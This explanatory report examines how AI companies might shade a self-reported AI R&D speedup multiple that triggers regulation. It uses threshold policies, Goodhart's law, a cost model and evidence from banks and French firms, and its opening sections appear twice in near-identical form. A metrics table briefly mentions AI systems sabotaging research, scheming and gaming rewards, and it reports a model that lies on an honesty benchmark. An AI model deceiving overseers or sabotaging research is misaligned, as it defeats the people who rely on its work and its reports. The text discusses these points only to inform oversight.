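# How firms can shade a self-reported AI research speedup when a number triggers regulation, and how to make it harder

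## The speedup multiple, the trigger and the firm's own report

AI companies increasingly use their AI systems to do the research that produces the next ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It says that in March 2026 AI completed 1% of its research and development (R&D) work while people supervised only at a high level, and that by August the share had reached 26%. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) collect these figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and ask whether the trend could lead to years of progress happening in months. The evidence so far is preliminary, but the possibility has led some people to propose that governments, or the companies themselves, should act once AI research runs a stated number of times faster than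 before, such as twice as fast.

That number is the speedup multiple, which is how many times faster AI research, or the improvement of AI models, goes now than in a stated comparison period or condition. The developer usually calculates it, because it holds the records of who did what, how long it took and how each model scored. So the firm that would face regulation if the number were high is also the one that calculates it.

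### Two different things called a speedup

Task uplift is how much faster people finish particular tasks with AI than without it. A firm can measure it by timing people on similar tasks with and without AI or, with less effort, by asking its staff. The pace of capability progress is how quickly a firm's models improve on a fixed scale, in points per year. The firm can turn this into a multiple by dividing the current rate by the rate in some earlier period.

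A large task uplift can produce only a small change in the pace of research. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that AI makes coding five times faster, coding fills 40% of a researcher's week, and nothing else speeds up. Work that took 100 hours now takes 68, made up of 60 hours of everything else and 8 hours of coding, so the researcher works about 1.47 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the figure would be only 1.67. But researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and the company has no more chips than before. If research output grows with the square root of labour and the square root of computing power, 1.47 times the labour yields about 1.21 times the output.

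Better algorithms are also only part of why models improve. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, a year brings 3 times the computing power and 3 times the algorithmic efficiency, for a 9-fold "effective scaleup". If only the algorithmic part runs 1.21 times as fast, the year brings roughly an 11-fold scaleup. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9). Pace is therefore measured on a logarithmic scale, where an 11-fold scaleup is about 1.1 times the original pace. Without the step that assumes computing power holds research back, the result is still only about 1.24.

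Anthropic makes the same point in a footnote, noting that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Its policy previously referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explains on the policy's update page that this could mean doubling either progress in aggregate capabilities or productivity. Since April 2026, the policy has explicitly meant progress in aggregate capabilities.

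Some published numbers look like speedup multiples but belong to neither kind. OpenAI logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour in its research organisation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This ratio counts AI effort and doesn't directly show how much sooner a project finishes or how much faster the models improve. OpenAI says hard-to-automate tasks and computing power may limit progress.

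Another issue is attribution, or how much of a faster pace is due to AI. OpenAI's count of experiments per active experimenter hit a record in August 2026, and OpenAI notes that the rise coincided with both wider use of its coding agent and more available computing power. A pace multiple of 2 might come from more chips and staff, with AI adding little.

### Trigger and shading

A trigger is a value of the reported multiple that brings a stated consequence, such as extra reporting, an audit or a limit on training. If a rule requires a developer to admit an auditor within 60 days once its multiple reaches 2, the trigger is 2. A promise to "watch closely for acceleration" contains no trigger because it specifies neither a value nor a consequence.

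Shading means choosing, among defensible methods or wordings, the one that puts the number on the favourable side, without inventing data. Suppose a firm's models gained 24 points over the past year, and that over the last four months they gained at a rate of 30 points a year. Suppose also that the earlier pace was 12 points a year on average, and 15 in its best long stretch. The firm can then report:

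- 24 ÷ 15 = 1.6
- 24 ÷ 12 = 2.0
- 30 ÷ 15 = 2.0
- 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5

Each ratio can be reasonably defended. If the trigger is 2, only the first ratio, 1.6, falls below it, and a firm that reported that figure would not be lying.

Falsifying data is different from shading. If the firm records 20 points where its logs show 24, an outsider who applies the same method to the logs will get a different answer. If the firm has only shaded its number, the outsider will get the same answer as the firm and will learn more only by trying the other three methods. A firm that computes all four ratios and publishes only the lowest is in a grey zone, because it has misled its readers without printing a false figure. I would still count that as shading, but an enforcement lawyer may not.

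## The speedup multiple, the trigger and the firm's own report

AI companies increasingly use their own AI systems to do the research that produces the next ones. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development (R&D) work in August 2026 while people supervised only at a high level, compared with 1% in March. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) collect these figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and ask whether the trend could squeeze years of progress into months. The evidence so far is preliminary, but the possibility has led some people to propose that governments, or the companies themselves, should act once AI research runs a stated number of times faster than before, for example twice as fast.

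That number is the speedup multiple, which is how many times faster AI research, or the improvement of AI models, goes now than in a stated comparison period or condition. The developer usually calculates it, because the company holds the records of who did what, how long it took and how each model scored. So the firm calculating the number is also the one that would face regulation if it were high.

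### Two different things called a speedup

Task uplift is how much faster people finish particular tasks with AI than without it. A firm can measure it by timing people on similar tasks with and without AI or, with less effort, by asking its staff. The pace of capability progress is how quickly a developer's models improve on a fixed scale, in points per year. To get a multiple, the firm divides the current pace by the pace in an earlier period.

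A large task uplift can produce a much smaller increase in the pace of research. Suppose AI makes coding five times faster, coding fills 40% of a researcher's week, and nothing else speeds up. Work that took 100 hours now takes 68, made up of 60 hours of other work and 8 of coding, so the researcher works about 1.47 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the figure would be only 1.67. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and suppose the company has no more chips than before. If research output grows with the square root of both labour and computing power, 1.47 times the labour yields about 1.21 times the output.

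Better algorithms are also only part of why models improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives an example in which a year brings 3 times the computing power and 3 times the algorithmic efficiency, a 9-fold "effective scaleup". If only the algorithmic part runs 1.21 times as fast, the year brings roughly an 11-fold scaleup. Twice the pace would mean two years of progress in one, or a 9 × 9 = 81-fold scaleup. On this logarithmic scale, an 11-fold scaleup is about 1.1 times the original pace. Someone who doubts that computing power holds research back can drop that step, and the pace is still only about 1.24 times the original.

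Anthropic notes in a footnote that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. An earlier wording of its own threshold referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy's update page that readers could take this to mean either doubled progress in aggregate capabilities or doubled researcher productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic rewrote the text to make clear that it meant doubled progress in aggregate capabilities.

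Some published numbers look like speedup multiples but are neither kind. OpenAI logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour in its research organisation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). That figure measures how much AI effort goes in, but does not directly measure how much sooner a project finishes or how much faster the models improve.

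Attribution also matters, because AI may account for only part of a faster pace. A pace multiple of 2 might come mostly from more chips and staff. OpenAI's count of experiments per active experimenter hit a record in August 2026, but OpenAI notes that the rise coincided with both wider use of its coding agent and more available computing power.

### Trigger and shading

A trigger is a value of the reported multiple that sets off a stated consequence, such as extra reporting, an audit or a limit on training. If a rule says that a developer whose multiple reaches 2 must admit an auditor within 60 days, the trigger is 2. A promise to "watch closely for acceleration" contains no trigger, because it names neither a value nor a consequence.

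Shading means choosing, among defensible methods or wordings, the one that puts the number on the favourable side, without inventing data. Suppose a firm's models gained 24 points over the past year, and over the last four months gained at a rate of 30 points a year. Suppose also that the earlier pace was 12 points a year on average, and 15 in its best long stretch. The firm can then report any of these:

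- 24 ÷ 15 = 1.6
- 24 ÷ 12 = 2.0
- 30 ÷ 15 = 2.0
- 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5

Each ratio can be reasonably defended. Only the first, 1.6, is below a trigger of 2, and a firm that reports it has not lied.

Shading is different from falsifying data. If the firm writes down 20 points where its logs show 24, an outsider who applies the same method to the logs will get a different answer. If the firm has only shaded its report, the outsider will get the same answer and learn something new only by trying the other three methods. A firm that computes all four ratios and publishes only the lowest is a borderline case, because it has misled its readers without printing a false figure. This report counts that as shading, though a regulator might describe it more harshly.

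### The thresholds developers have set for themselves

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, contains a threshold for "automated R&D". Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The speedup multiple applies to the second condition.

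For that second case, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in aggregate capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research. The rate must also be double the fastest progress it has observed over at least three model generations without such contributions. It must also be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automation, rather than headcount, computing power or general productivity, in such a way that the continuing trend would probably bring still greater acceleration.

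Parts of this make the threshold easier to reach than a bare "2x", because Anthropic can rely on an expectation instead of a finished measurement and doesn't have to prove what caused the speedup. Other parts make it harder, because the higher of the two comparison rates counts and Anthropic itself judges what rate it would have expected.

The July revision also settled how to treat an AI speedup that is offset by a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose progress from everything except AI falls to half its old pace, and AI doubles what is left. Research is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but the observed pace is unchanged. Anthropic states in its changelog that it would not consider the threshold crossed, because the slowdown could go on cancelling the gain from AI and the trend might simply continue. That is reasonable if the aim is to catch a runaway process. But a regulator who copied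 the 2x threshold without noticing this would have a trigger that a chip shortage could switch off. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Crossing the threshold does not by itself stop anything. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI-development activity, systematic checks on its models' behaviour, and published risk reports with outside review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the commitment at this threshold as one to pursue the relevant goals in the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic calls public targets, not hard commitments. Two consequences are firmer. Outside review becomes compulsory if a risk report covers a model past the threshold and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version. Anthropic also promises to delay development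 where necessary if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor at that level can contain the risk.

OpenAI's equivalent is its *Preparedness Framework*, which lists AI self-improvement as a category of risk. OpenAI commits not to deploy very capable models until it has built safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. The framework has two levels, and a numerical sign of the higher one, "Critical", is new model generations arriving five times as fast for several months. A critic on the LessWrong forum argues in *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* that this threshold is triggered too late, after about three years' worth of progress. That figure is right if "several" means seven, since seven months at five times the pace is 35 months of ordinary progress.

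The critic's other complaints matter more for shading. OpenAI certifies the result itself, and its framework has no working definition of a generational improvement, no way of equating one release with another and no fixed number of months. The critic wants OpenAI to halt when its models can complete tasks that take a skilled person two months, with a 50% success rate on the measure used by the evaluation group METR. An independent body would decide when that point had been reached. OpenAI's 5 and Anthropic's 2 don't show which firm is stricter, because OpenAI counts generations of models and Anthropic measures aggregate capability.

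OpenAI's obligations at Critical are less settled. When the current framework came out in April 2025, another forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses at that level. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the document, so the fivefold figure may not last. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it declared its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. Companies do sometimes announce that they have crossed their own thresholds, at least when the threshold concerns a model's capabilities rather than the speed of research.

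Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covers machine-learning research. Its September 2025 edition defined the acceleration level as AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and called for tighter security around models that reach it. The definition includes no number, so the company has to decide what "substantially" means.

### Proposals for outside consequences

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, later proposed specifying which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, setting thresholds through careful analysis, and encouraging any company that exceeds one to move computing power and staff into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely.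 IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to draft the guidelines, but it does not specify a speedup multiple or ask anyone to commit now to acting on one.

In their September paper, Chan and colleagues go further and suggest that policymakers consider requiring standardised reports to governments and outside auditors on how much of AI research AI does and how fast models are improving. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose firms would have to report. They also raise the possibility of limiting how far capabilities may increase within a given period, but give no figure. Such a limit would work as a trigger on pace, and because it sets an amount per period, it would need no earlier baseline to divide by.

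The two groups disagree about compulsory disclosure. IFP lists much the same information as useful, including how quickly each company's models progress and why, but recommends that companies share it voluntarily and that legal mandates cover only risk management. Its thresholds would then rely on numbers that firms volunteered. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has called for companies to be required to publicly disclose progress towards AI that improves itself. In December 2026 OpenAI also proposed shared limits on future systems, with developers showing adequate safeguards at each step. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one common metric and left the exact threshold open.

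*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed list of things to report. Its 14 proposed metrics cover the extent of automation, AI progress, and how well people can still oversee the work.

| No. | Metric | What it records | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI R&D evaluations | AI scores on research tasks, such as replicating papers | automation, progress |
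| 2 | Human–AI comparison trials | Gaps between AI-only, human-only and mixed teams | automation, progress, oversight |
| 3 | Oversight red-teaming | How often controls catch an AI system under instructions to sabotage research | oversight |
| 4 | Misalignment evaluations | Tendencies towards sabotage, scheming or gaming of rewards | oversight |
| 5 | Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a fixed score | automation, progress |
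| 6 | Staff surveys | Self-reported AI use and productivity gains | automation, progress, oversight |
| 7 | AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in choosing research agendas, training runs and deployments | automation, oversight |
| 8 | Researcher time | Hours spent on each activity | automation, oversight |
| 9 | Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI-generated work with defects, by level of review | oversight |
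| 10 | Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts by AI to undermine research | oversight |
| 11 | Researcher headcount | Number, seniority and spread of performance | automation, progress, oversight |
| 12 | Compute distribution | How computing power divides among R&D activities | automation |
| 13 | Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of R&D spending | automation |
| 14 | Permission lists | What AI may do at each level of human approval | automation, oversight |

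Metrics 2 and 6 are the closest to task uplift, and metric 5 is the closest to pace. Yet Chan and colleagues pick out metrics 7, 10, 12 and 13 as promising for confidential reporting to governments, and none of these measures speed. They stress that no single metric tracks automation perfectly and that the metrics work best in combination. Using several metrics together also makes shading harder, since a firm that reported a low pace figure would have to reconcile it with its own spending and staffing numbers.

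### No law uses a speedup multiple

None of the laws or bills that IFP reviewed in August 2026 contains a numerical speedup trigger. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that cover models they use internally, but IFP finds that neither requires any disclosure specific to automated R&D. Chan and colleagues, who also cite the European Union's code of practice, similarly concluded in September that existing mandatory reporting either covers internal research use poorly or names no indicators to report.

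Two bills in the US Congress come closer to such a trigger. The FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, has something like an acceleration trigger. A developer would have to report an internal model that has shown, unprompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research, including in ways that could significantly compress timelines. The provision IFP quotes gives no number, so the developer would have to decide what counts as material.

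The law is linked to the companies' own multiples in one indirect way. State law requires a published framework, so a threshold that a firm wrote for itself can end up in a document with legal standing. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU code, and the document carries over relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework. The firm still chooses the threshold and makes the measurement. No developer has yet had to report a speedup multiple knowing that a high one would bring a legal penalty or restriction. The claim that firms would shade such a report is therefore a prediction, and the evidence for it has to come from their incentives and from how companies have behaved around numerical thresholds in other industries.

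## Estimating how strongly a firm will want a lower number

Whether a firm will shade its speedup multiple depends mostly on what crossing the trigger would cost, what a high figure might earn, how likely a penalty is, and how much room the measurement method leaves for shading. Regulators can make rough estimates of all four before designing any safeguard. A firm has little reason to shade if crossing 2x only means filling in an extra form, but having to halt a large training run would give it a strong reason.

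### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Officials notice that two quantities move together, use one to control the other, and find that they no longer move together. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) attributes the more familiar version, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, to Strathern in 1997.

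Campbell's law is closer to the speedup problem. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the social scientist Donald Campbell, who held that the more people use a number for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and that the number will also distort the activity it is supposed to track. So a trigger could change the research as well as the report. For example, a lab that wants a low multiple might keep its AI systems off the projects that count towards it.

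Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can diverge from a goal. In each, a regulator cares about something it can't observe directly (here, how much AI research has actually sped up) and must act on a proxy (the reported multiple).

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the measurement can be off by 0.3 either way, some firms that report 2.1 are really at 1.9, and a regulator who acts on the highest reports will pick out some firms whose measurements came out too high by chance, even if every firm reports honestly. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online commentary, reasonably objects that this doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. Noise still matters for shading, because a firm that measures several times can report the lowest result.

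Extremal Goodhart happens when a proxy moves outside the range in which people first checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit. Benchmarks have a similar problem once models answer nearly every question correctly. Scores can then barely rise however fast the models improve, so they understate rapid progress.

Causal Goodhart happens when the regulator's action breaks the link between a measure and what it is meant to track. Suppose benchmark scores and research ability both rise with computing power, and the regulator caps computing power. The remaining differences in scores will have other causes, so the scores may become a poorer guide to research ability.

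Adversarial Goodhart, which involves another party with different goals, is the variant that matters most here. One form is the "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, a regulatory trigger gives a firm a reason to lower its number, when before the rule it had no particular reason to care whether its multiple was 1.9 or 2.1. The firm can lower it by changing something the regulator had treated as fixed, such as the choice of baseline.

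The same commentary criticises "adversarial" as too broad a category to be much use. This is a problem for rule writers because the label covers several kinds of behaviour that need different safeguards.

### What a firm near the trigger can do

| Response | Reported multiple | Actual research | Do regulators want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly and cross | 2 or more | Unchanged | Yes |
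| Shade | Just under 2 | Unchanged | No |
| Falsify | Just under 2 | Unchanged | No |
| Slow down for real | Just under 2 | Slower | Yes, if they want a slower pace |
| Move or relabel work | Just under 2 | Same work, elsewhere or under another name | No |
| Stop measuring | None | Unchanged | No |

Slowing down is the hardest response to judge. A firm that slows to 1.9x has done what the regulator wanted if the trigger is meant to hold back AI progress, but if the trigger is meant to bring in an auditor, the regulator has learned less than it wanted to. A firm could also slow down only during the measurement and then catch up.

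A firm could move work by sending AI-run experiments to an affiliate outside the rule, or by calling them product engineering. AI companies have already made similar arguments about their own thresholds. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety policies, describes several cases. In one, xAI had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

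xAI later released a model that came in at 49%. A single result just under a threshold doesn't prove much, since the company may have trained the model to be more honest, or the result may be chance.

A firm may also avoid a trigger by not measuring. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, which under its framework should have brought in safeguards against misaligned behaviour. As Gallagher recounts, OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI says it has no robust way to evaluate that ability. Two critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. Either way, a speedup rule should specify what happens if a firm reports no number, because firms near the threshold may otherwise say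 they can't calculate one.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the trigger is a 2x speedup, and crossing it costs the firm $500 million in delays, audits and lost business. If the firm shades its report, it faces an expected penalty (the penalty times the chance of paying it) of $100 million. That could be a 10% chance of losing $1 billion or a 50% chance of losing $200 million.

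Shading also has a cost, because the firm has to find a defensible method, persuade its staff to sign off on it and risk its reputation. Suppose this cost is $400 million times the square of the amount by which the firm lowers its number. Lowering it by 0.1 costs only $4 million, because reporting 2.0 instead of 2.1 doesn't look odd. Lowering it by 1 costs $400 million, because the firm then has to combine several choices of method that are hard to defend.

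A firm that shades will go just under 2 and no further, because every extra bit of gap costs more and gains nothing.

| True multiple | Cost of reporting just under 2 | Cost of crossing | What the firm reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | $100m + $16m = $116m | $500m | Just under 2 |
| 2.5 | $100m + $100m = $200m | $500m | Just under 2 |
| 2.9 | $100m + $324m = $424m | $500m | Just under 2 |
| 3.2 | $100m + $576m = $676m | $500m | 3.2 |

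The two costs are equal at a true multiple of 3, so every firm between 2x and 3x reports just under 2x. In general, with amounts in millions of dollars:

highest true multiple worth hiding = 2 + √((cost of crossing − expected penalty) ÷ 400)

With an expected penalty of $400 million the limit falls to 2.5, and at $500 million no firm shades. The penalties in existing AI law are far smaller. California's SB 53 has a maximum of $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher. If a penalty of that size applied to a shaded report and detection were certain, the limit would be about 3.1, practically the same as with no penalty.

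The 400 in the formula represents how tight the method is. If a looser rule lowers it to 100, firms with true multiples up to 4 can report less than 2. If a stricter method raises it to 1,600, only firms with true multiples up to 2.5 can do so, with the penalty still at $100 million. In this example, quadrupling the cost of shading helps as much as quadrupling the penalty.

This also causes bunching. Suppose 300 reports have true multiples spread evenly from 1 to 4. If every firm is honest, 10 reports fall between 1.9 and 2.0. With an expected penalty of $100 million, 110 do, and none fall between 2 and 3. With an expected penalty of $400 million, 60 do, and none fall between 2 and 2.5. In real data, firms face different costs, so a regulator would see a bulge below the line and a dip above it instead of an empty stretch.

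Only a handful of companies would file reports with a regulator of frontier AI, so it won't have 300 of them. It could instead look for a single firm that reports speedups of 1.8, 1.9 and 1.9 while its AI does a growing share of its research.

Suppose that, besides shading or crossing, a firm can actually slow down, at a cost of $50 million for each 0.1 of speedup it gives up. A firm at 2.2 would pay $100 million to slow down or $116 million to shade, so it slows down. A firm at 2.5 would pay $250 million to slow down or $200 million to shade, so it shades. With the $100 million expected penalty, firms between 2 and 2.25 slow down and firms between 2.25 and 3 shade. If the expected penalty is above about $156 million, no firm shades, and every firm between 2 and 3 slows down.

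The reports look the same under either penalty, with 110 of them just below the threshold. This bunching shows that firms are responding to the trigger, but not whether they changed their research or only how they calculated the speedup. Telling the two apart requires a second measurement that the firm did not choose.

### Banks that measure their own trading risk

Banks provide the closest test of the model. They have to hold capital against possible trading losses, and the amount depends on a risk figure that each bank calculates itself. The figure, called value-at-risk, is a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. The bank chooses the modelling technique, the period of past data and the assumptions about how much prices move, so it has plenty of room to shade the figure.

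This case is useful because a bank's reported figure can soon be checked against its actual losses. If a bank reports a lower value-at-risk because it takes less risk, its losses will still exceed that figure about once in 100 days. If it lowers the figure without taking less risk, its losses will exceed it more often.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter, slightly below the 0.63 or so that accurate risk figures should produce. But when a bank's equity capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more breaches during that quarter. By the paper's rough estimate, a bank would have that many more breaches if it understated its risk by about 20%.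 Banks short of capital gain the most from a lower requirement, so banks understated their risk more when they had more to gain from it.

The financial crisis could explain this pattern without any shading, because badly prepared banks may have lost capital at the same time as their models failed. Begley and colleagues compare each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. This rules out lasting differences in skill and shocks that hit all banks, but not the possibility that a bank's model happened to get worse as the bank lost capital.

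They therefore also use a threshold in the rules. Regulators put a bank with up to four breaches in a year in a "Green" zone, and one with five to nine in a "Yellow" zone with closer scrutiny and higher capital charges. A bank likely to end up in Yellow anyway has less to lose from another breach than one that can still stay in Green. Banks in the Green group averaged 0.28 breaches in the next quarter, and those in the Yellow group averaged 2.38. Among banks with two to seven recent breaches, the averages were 0.50 and 2.48.

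That supports the incentive explanation, but I wouldn't rely on it heavily, because only 24 observations were in the Yellow group and a bank with more past breaches may just have a worse model. The result also suggests that a single threshold stops working on firms that have already crossed it, which is one argument for consequences that rise in steps.

When several banks lend jointly to the same borrower, each has to estimate the risk of the same loan. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that the banks with less capital reported lower risk. Differences between borrowers can't explain this, because the banks were assessing the same ones.

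The pressure also changed over time. The link between low capital and breaches was almost twice as strong for banks whose share price had just fallen by at least 5%, because raising new capital is harder then. In the quarter after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, a one-standard-deviation fall in equity was associated with 4.35 more breaches. So the figures were least reliable when regulators most needed them. For an AI developer, the pressure might peak during a race with a close rival, when a halt would hurt the firm most, so an estimate made in a quiet year could be much too low.

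The banks that Begley and colleagues studied had their numbers checked against actual losses every day, and regulators could raise their capital charges if the numbers failed. Nobody later observes the true speedup multiple, so a firm could get away with shading it more easily than the banks could.

### French firms with 49 employees

French firms with 50 or more employees have to set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme, among other duties. For years, tax data have shown a sharp peak in the number of firms at 49 employees and a drop at 50.

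*Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) treats this as a real response. In its model, a manager who could run a slightly larger firm stops at 49 workers because a few more aren't worth the extra duties, while a manager who could run a much larger one accepts the duties and grows. Similarly, in the speedup example, firms a little over the line report a number below it, while firms far over it report a number above it.

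The number of firms normally falls smoothly as firm size increases. Garicano and colleagues estimated what the rules cost from the bulge below 50 employees, the dip just above it and the shortage of larger firms. They put the cost at the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour and, given how rigid French wages are, a loss of 3.4% of GDP.

Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, rebuilt each firm's size from the social security records of its individual employees, using the same definition as the tax form. The peak at 49 disappeared in this second measurement, and many of the firms that declared 49 employees had more.

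The pattern is hard to explain as innocent error. The share of firms that declared fewer employees than their records showed rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold. Understating by exactly one employee jumped among firms that really had 50, understating by exactly two jumped among those with 51, and so on. Some firms more than 20 employees over the limit still understated by just enough to get under it.

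Askenazy and colleagues also considered whether their reconstruction was just noisy. Noise should produce a matching jump in firms that have 48 employees and overstate by one, but they found no such jump.

The headcount on the tax form generally didn't affect the firms' tax, so they faced no real sanction for misstating it. But it was often the only figure that unions and workers could see. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared size reached 50. It did not jump when the size calculated from the payroll reached 50, even though the law relies on a payroll-type measure.

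The same firms reported the same workers accurately in their social security declarations. The policy brief *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) explains that mistakes in these declarations expose a firm to heavy fines, and that payroll software has had to produce them automatically since 2006. Penalties and a fixed method seem to have kept that number accurate while the other fell below the threshold.

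One court case looks more like shading in the narrow sense. Workers claimed profit-sharing payments from a firm that said it had been too small to owe them. Two auditors applied complicated rules to count its employees, and each got a result on the side of the 50-employee threshold that suited their client. The works council's auditor calculated 50.31 employees in November 2004 and 50.00 in January 2005, while the employer's auditor calculated 49.98 and 49.67. The workers went to court in 2009, and France's supreme civil court settled the case in their favour in 2017.

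The banks were mostly misreporting, and so were many of the French firms. A regulator who had looked only at the sizes the French firms declared would have concluded that thousands of them were holding back their growth. The French rules may still have had some real effect. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms just below the line grew about as much on average as those just above it, but the real size of the firms below it varied slightly less from year to year. They do not claim that the rules had no costs.

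### Reasons to want a high number

An AI developer also has a reason to report a higher number, because investors like a company that is getting faster. Suppose that, in the worked example, reporting a multiple of 2 or more would be worth $200 million to the firm in a higher share price. Crossing the threshold would then cost a net $300 million instead of $500 million, and the highest multiple worth hiding would fall from 3 to about 2.7. If the higher share price were worth $700 million, the firm would gain a net $200 million by crossing. Firms with true multiples as low as 1.5 would then report 2, assuming that shading upwards costs the same as shading downwards.

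However, a firm may not give investors and the regulator the same number. It can tell investors how much AI speeds up individual tasks and give the regulator the smaller speedup in overall research progress, and both figures can be accurate.

Anthropic has had reasons to report both a higher and a lower speedup. In November 2026 the news outlet KSL reported that METR, an evaluation group, had reviewed the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to look fast. Yet METR judged that the company's public risk report from August "understates" the acceleration, so the prospect of a share sale did not push every published statement upwards.

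Competition may be part of the reason. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's redactions by saying that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. A firm may want investors to know that it is accelerating without letting rivals know how.

Staff can also push the number up. The employees who signed the July letter on pacing AI development, for example, may want it to trigger regulation. They might talk to the press or refuse to sign a shaded report. They might also overstate in surveys how much AI speeds them up, so a number based on staff opinions could be too high.

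Some firms say they want the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for that in September 2026. Whether such a firm gains from crossing the threshold depends on who has to stop. A firm that must pause alone loses ground to its rivals. Suppose that loss accounts for $400 million of the $500 million that crossing costs the firm. If crossing paused every developer instead, it would cost the firm only $100 million, the same as the expected penalty for shading, so the firm would gain nothing by shading. A firm that is ahead might even welcome a pause that keeps its competitors behind it.

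I think the pressure to report a lower number will usually outweigh the pressure to report a higher one when the consequence is burdensome and falls on one firm. If the consequence is light or applies to every firm, the direction is much less clear, and the rule also needs to guard against inflated numbers.

### Bias without any intention

The worked example assumes a firm that adds up the costs and decides to shade its number, but much of the real bias may come from people who believe they are reporting honestly.

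Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Under that policy, a model that crossed certain thresholds could have forced a slowdown while competitors carried on. Karnofsky also says he doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. He may be right, but someone inside the company is badly placed to know, because a judgement distorted by pressure usually feels like any other.

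Suppose a team calculates its multiple and gets 2.1, which would trigger an audit. The team checks its work carefully, finds that it counted one model twice, and corrects the figure to 1.9, which avoids the audit. If the first answer had been 1.9, nobody would have checked so carefully, and an error that made the figure too low would have stayed in. Each correction is right, and every member of the team is honest. Over many reports the numbers will still come out too low, because the team looks for mistakes mainly when it dislikes the answer.

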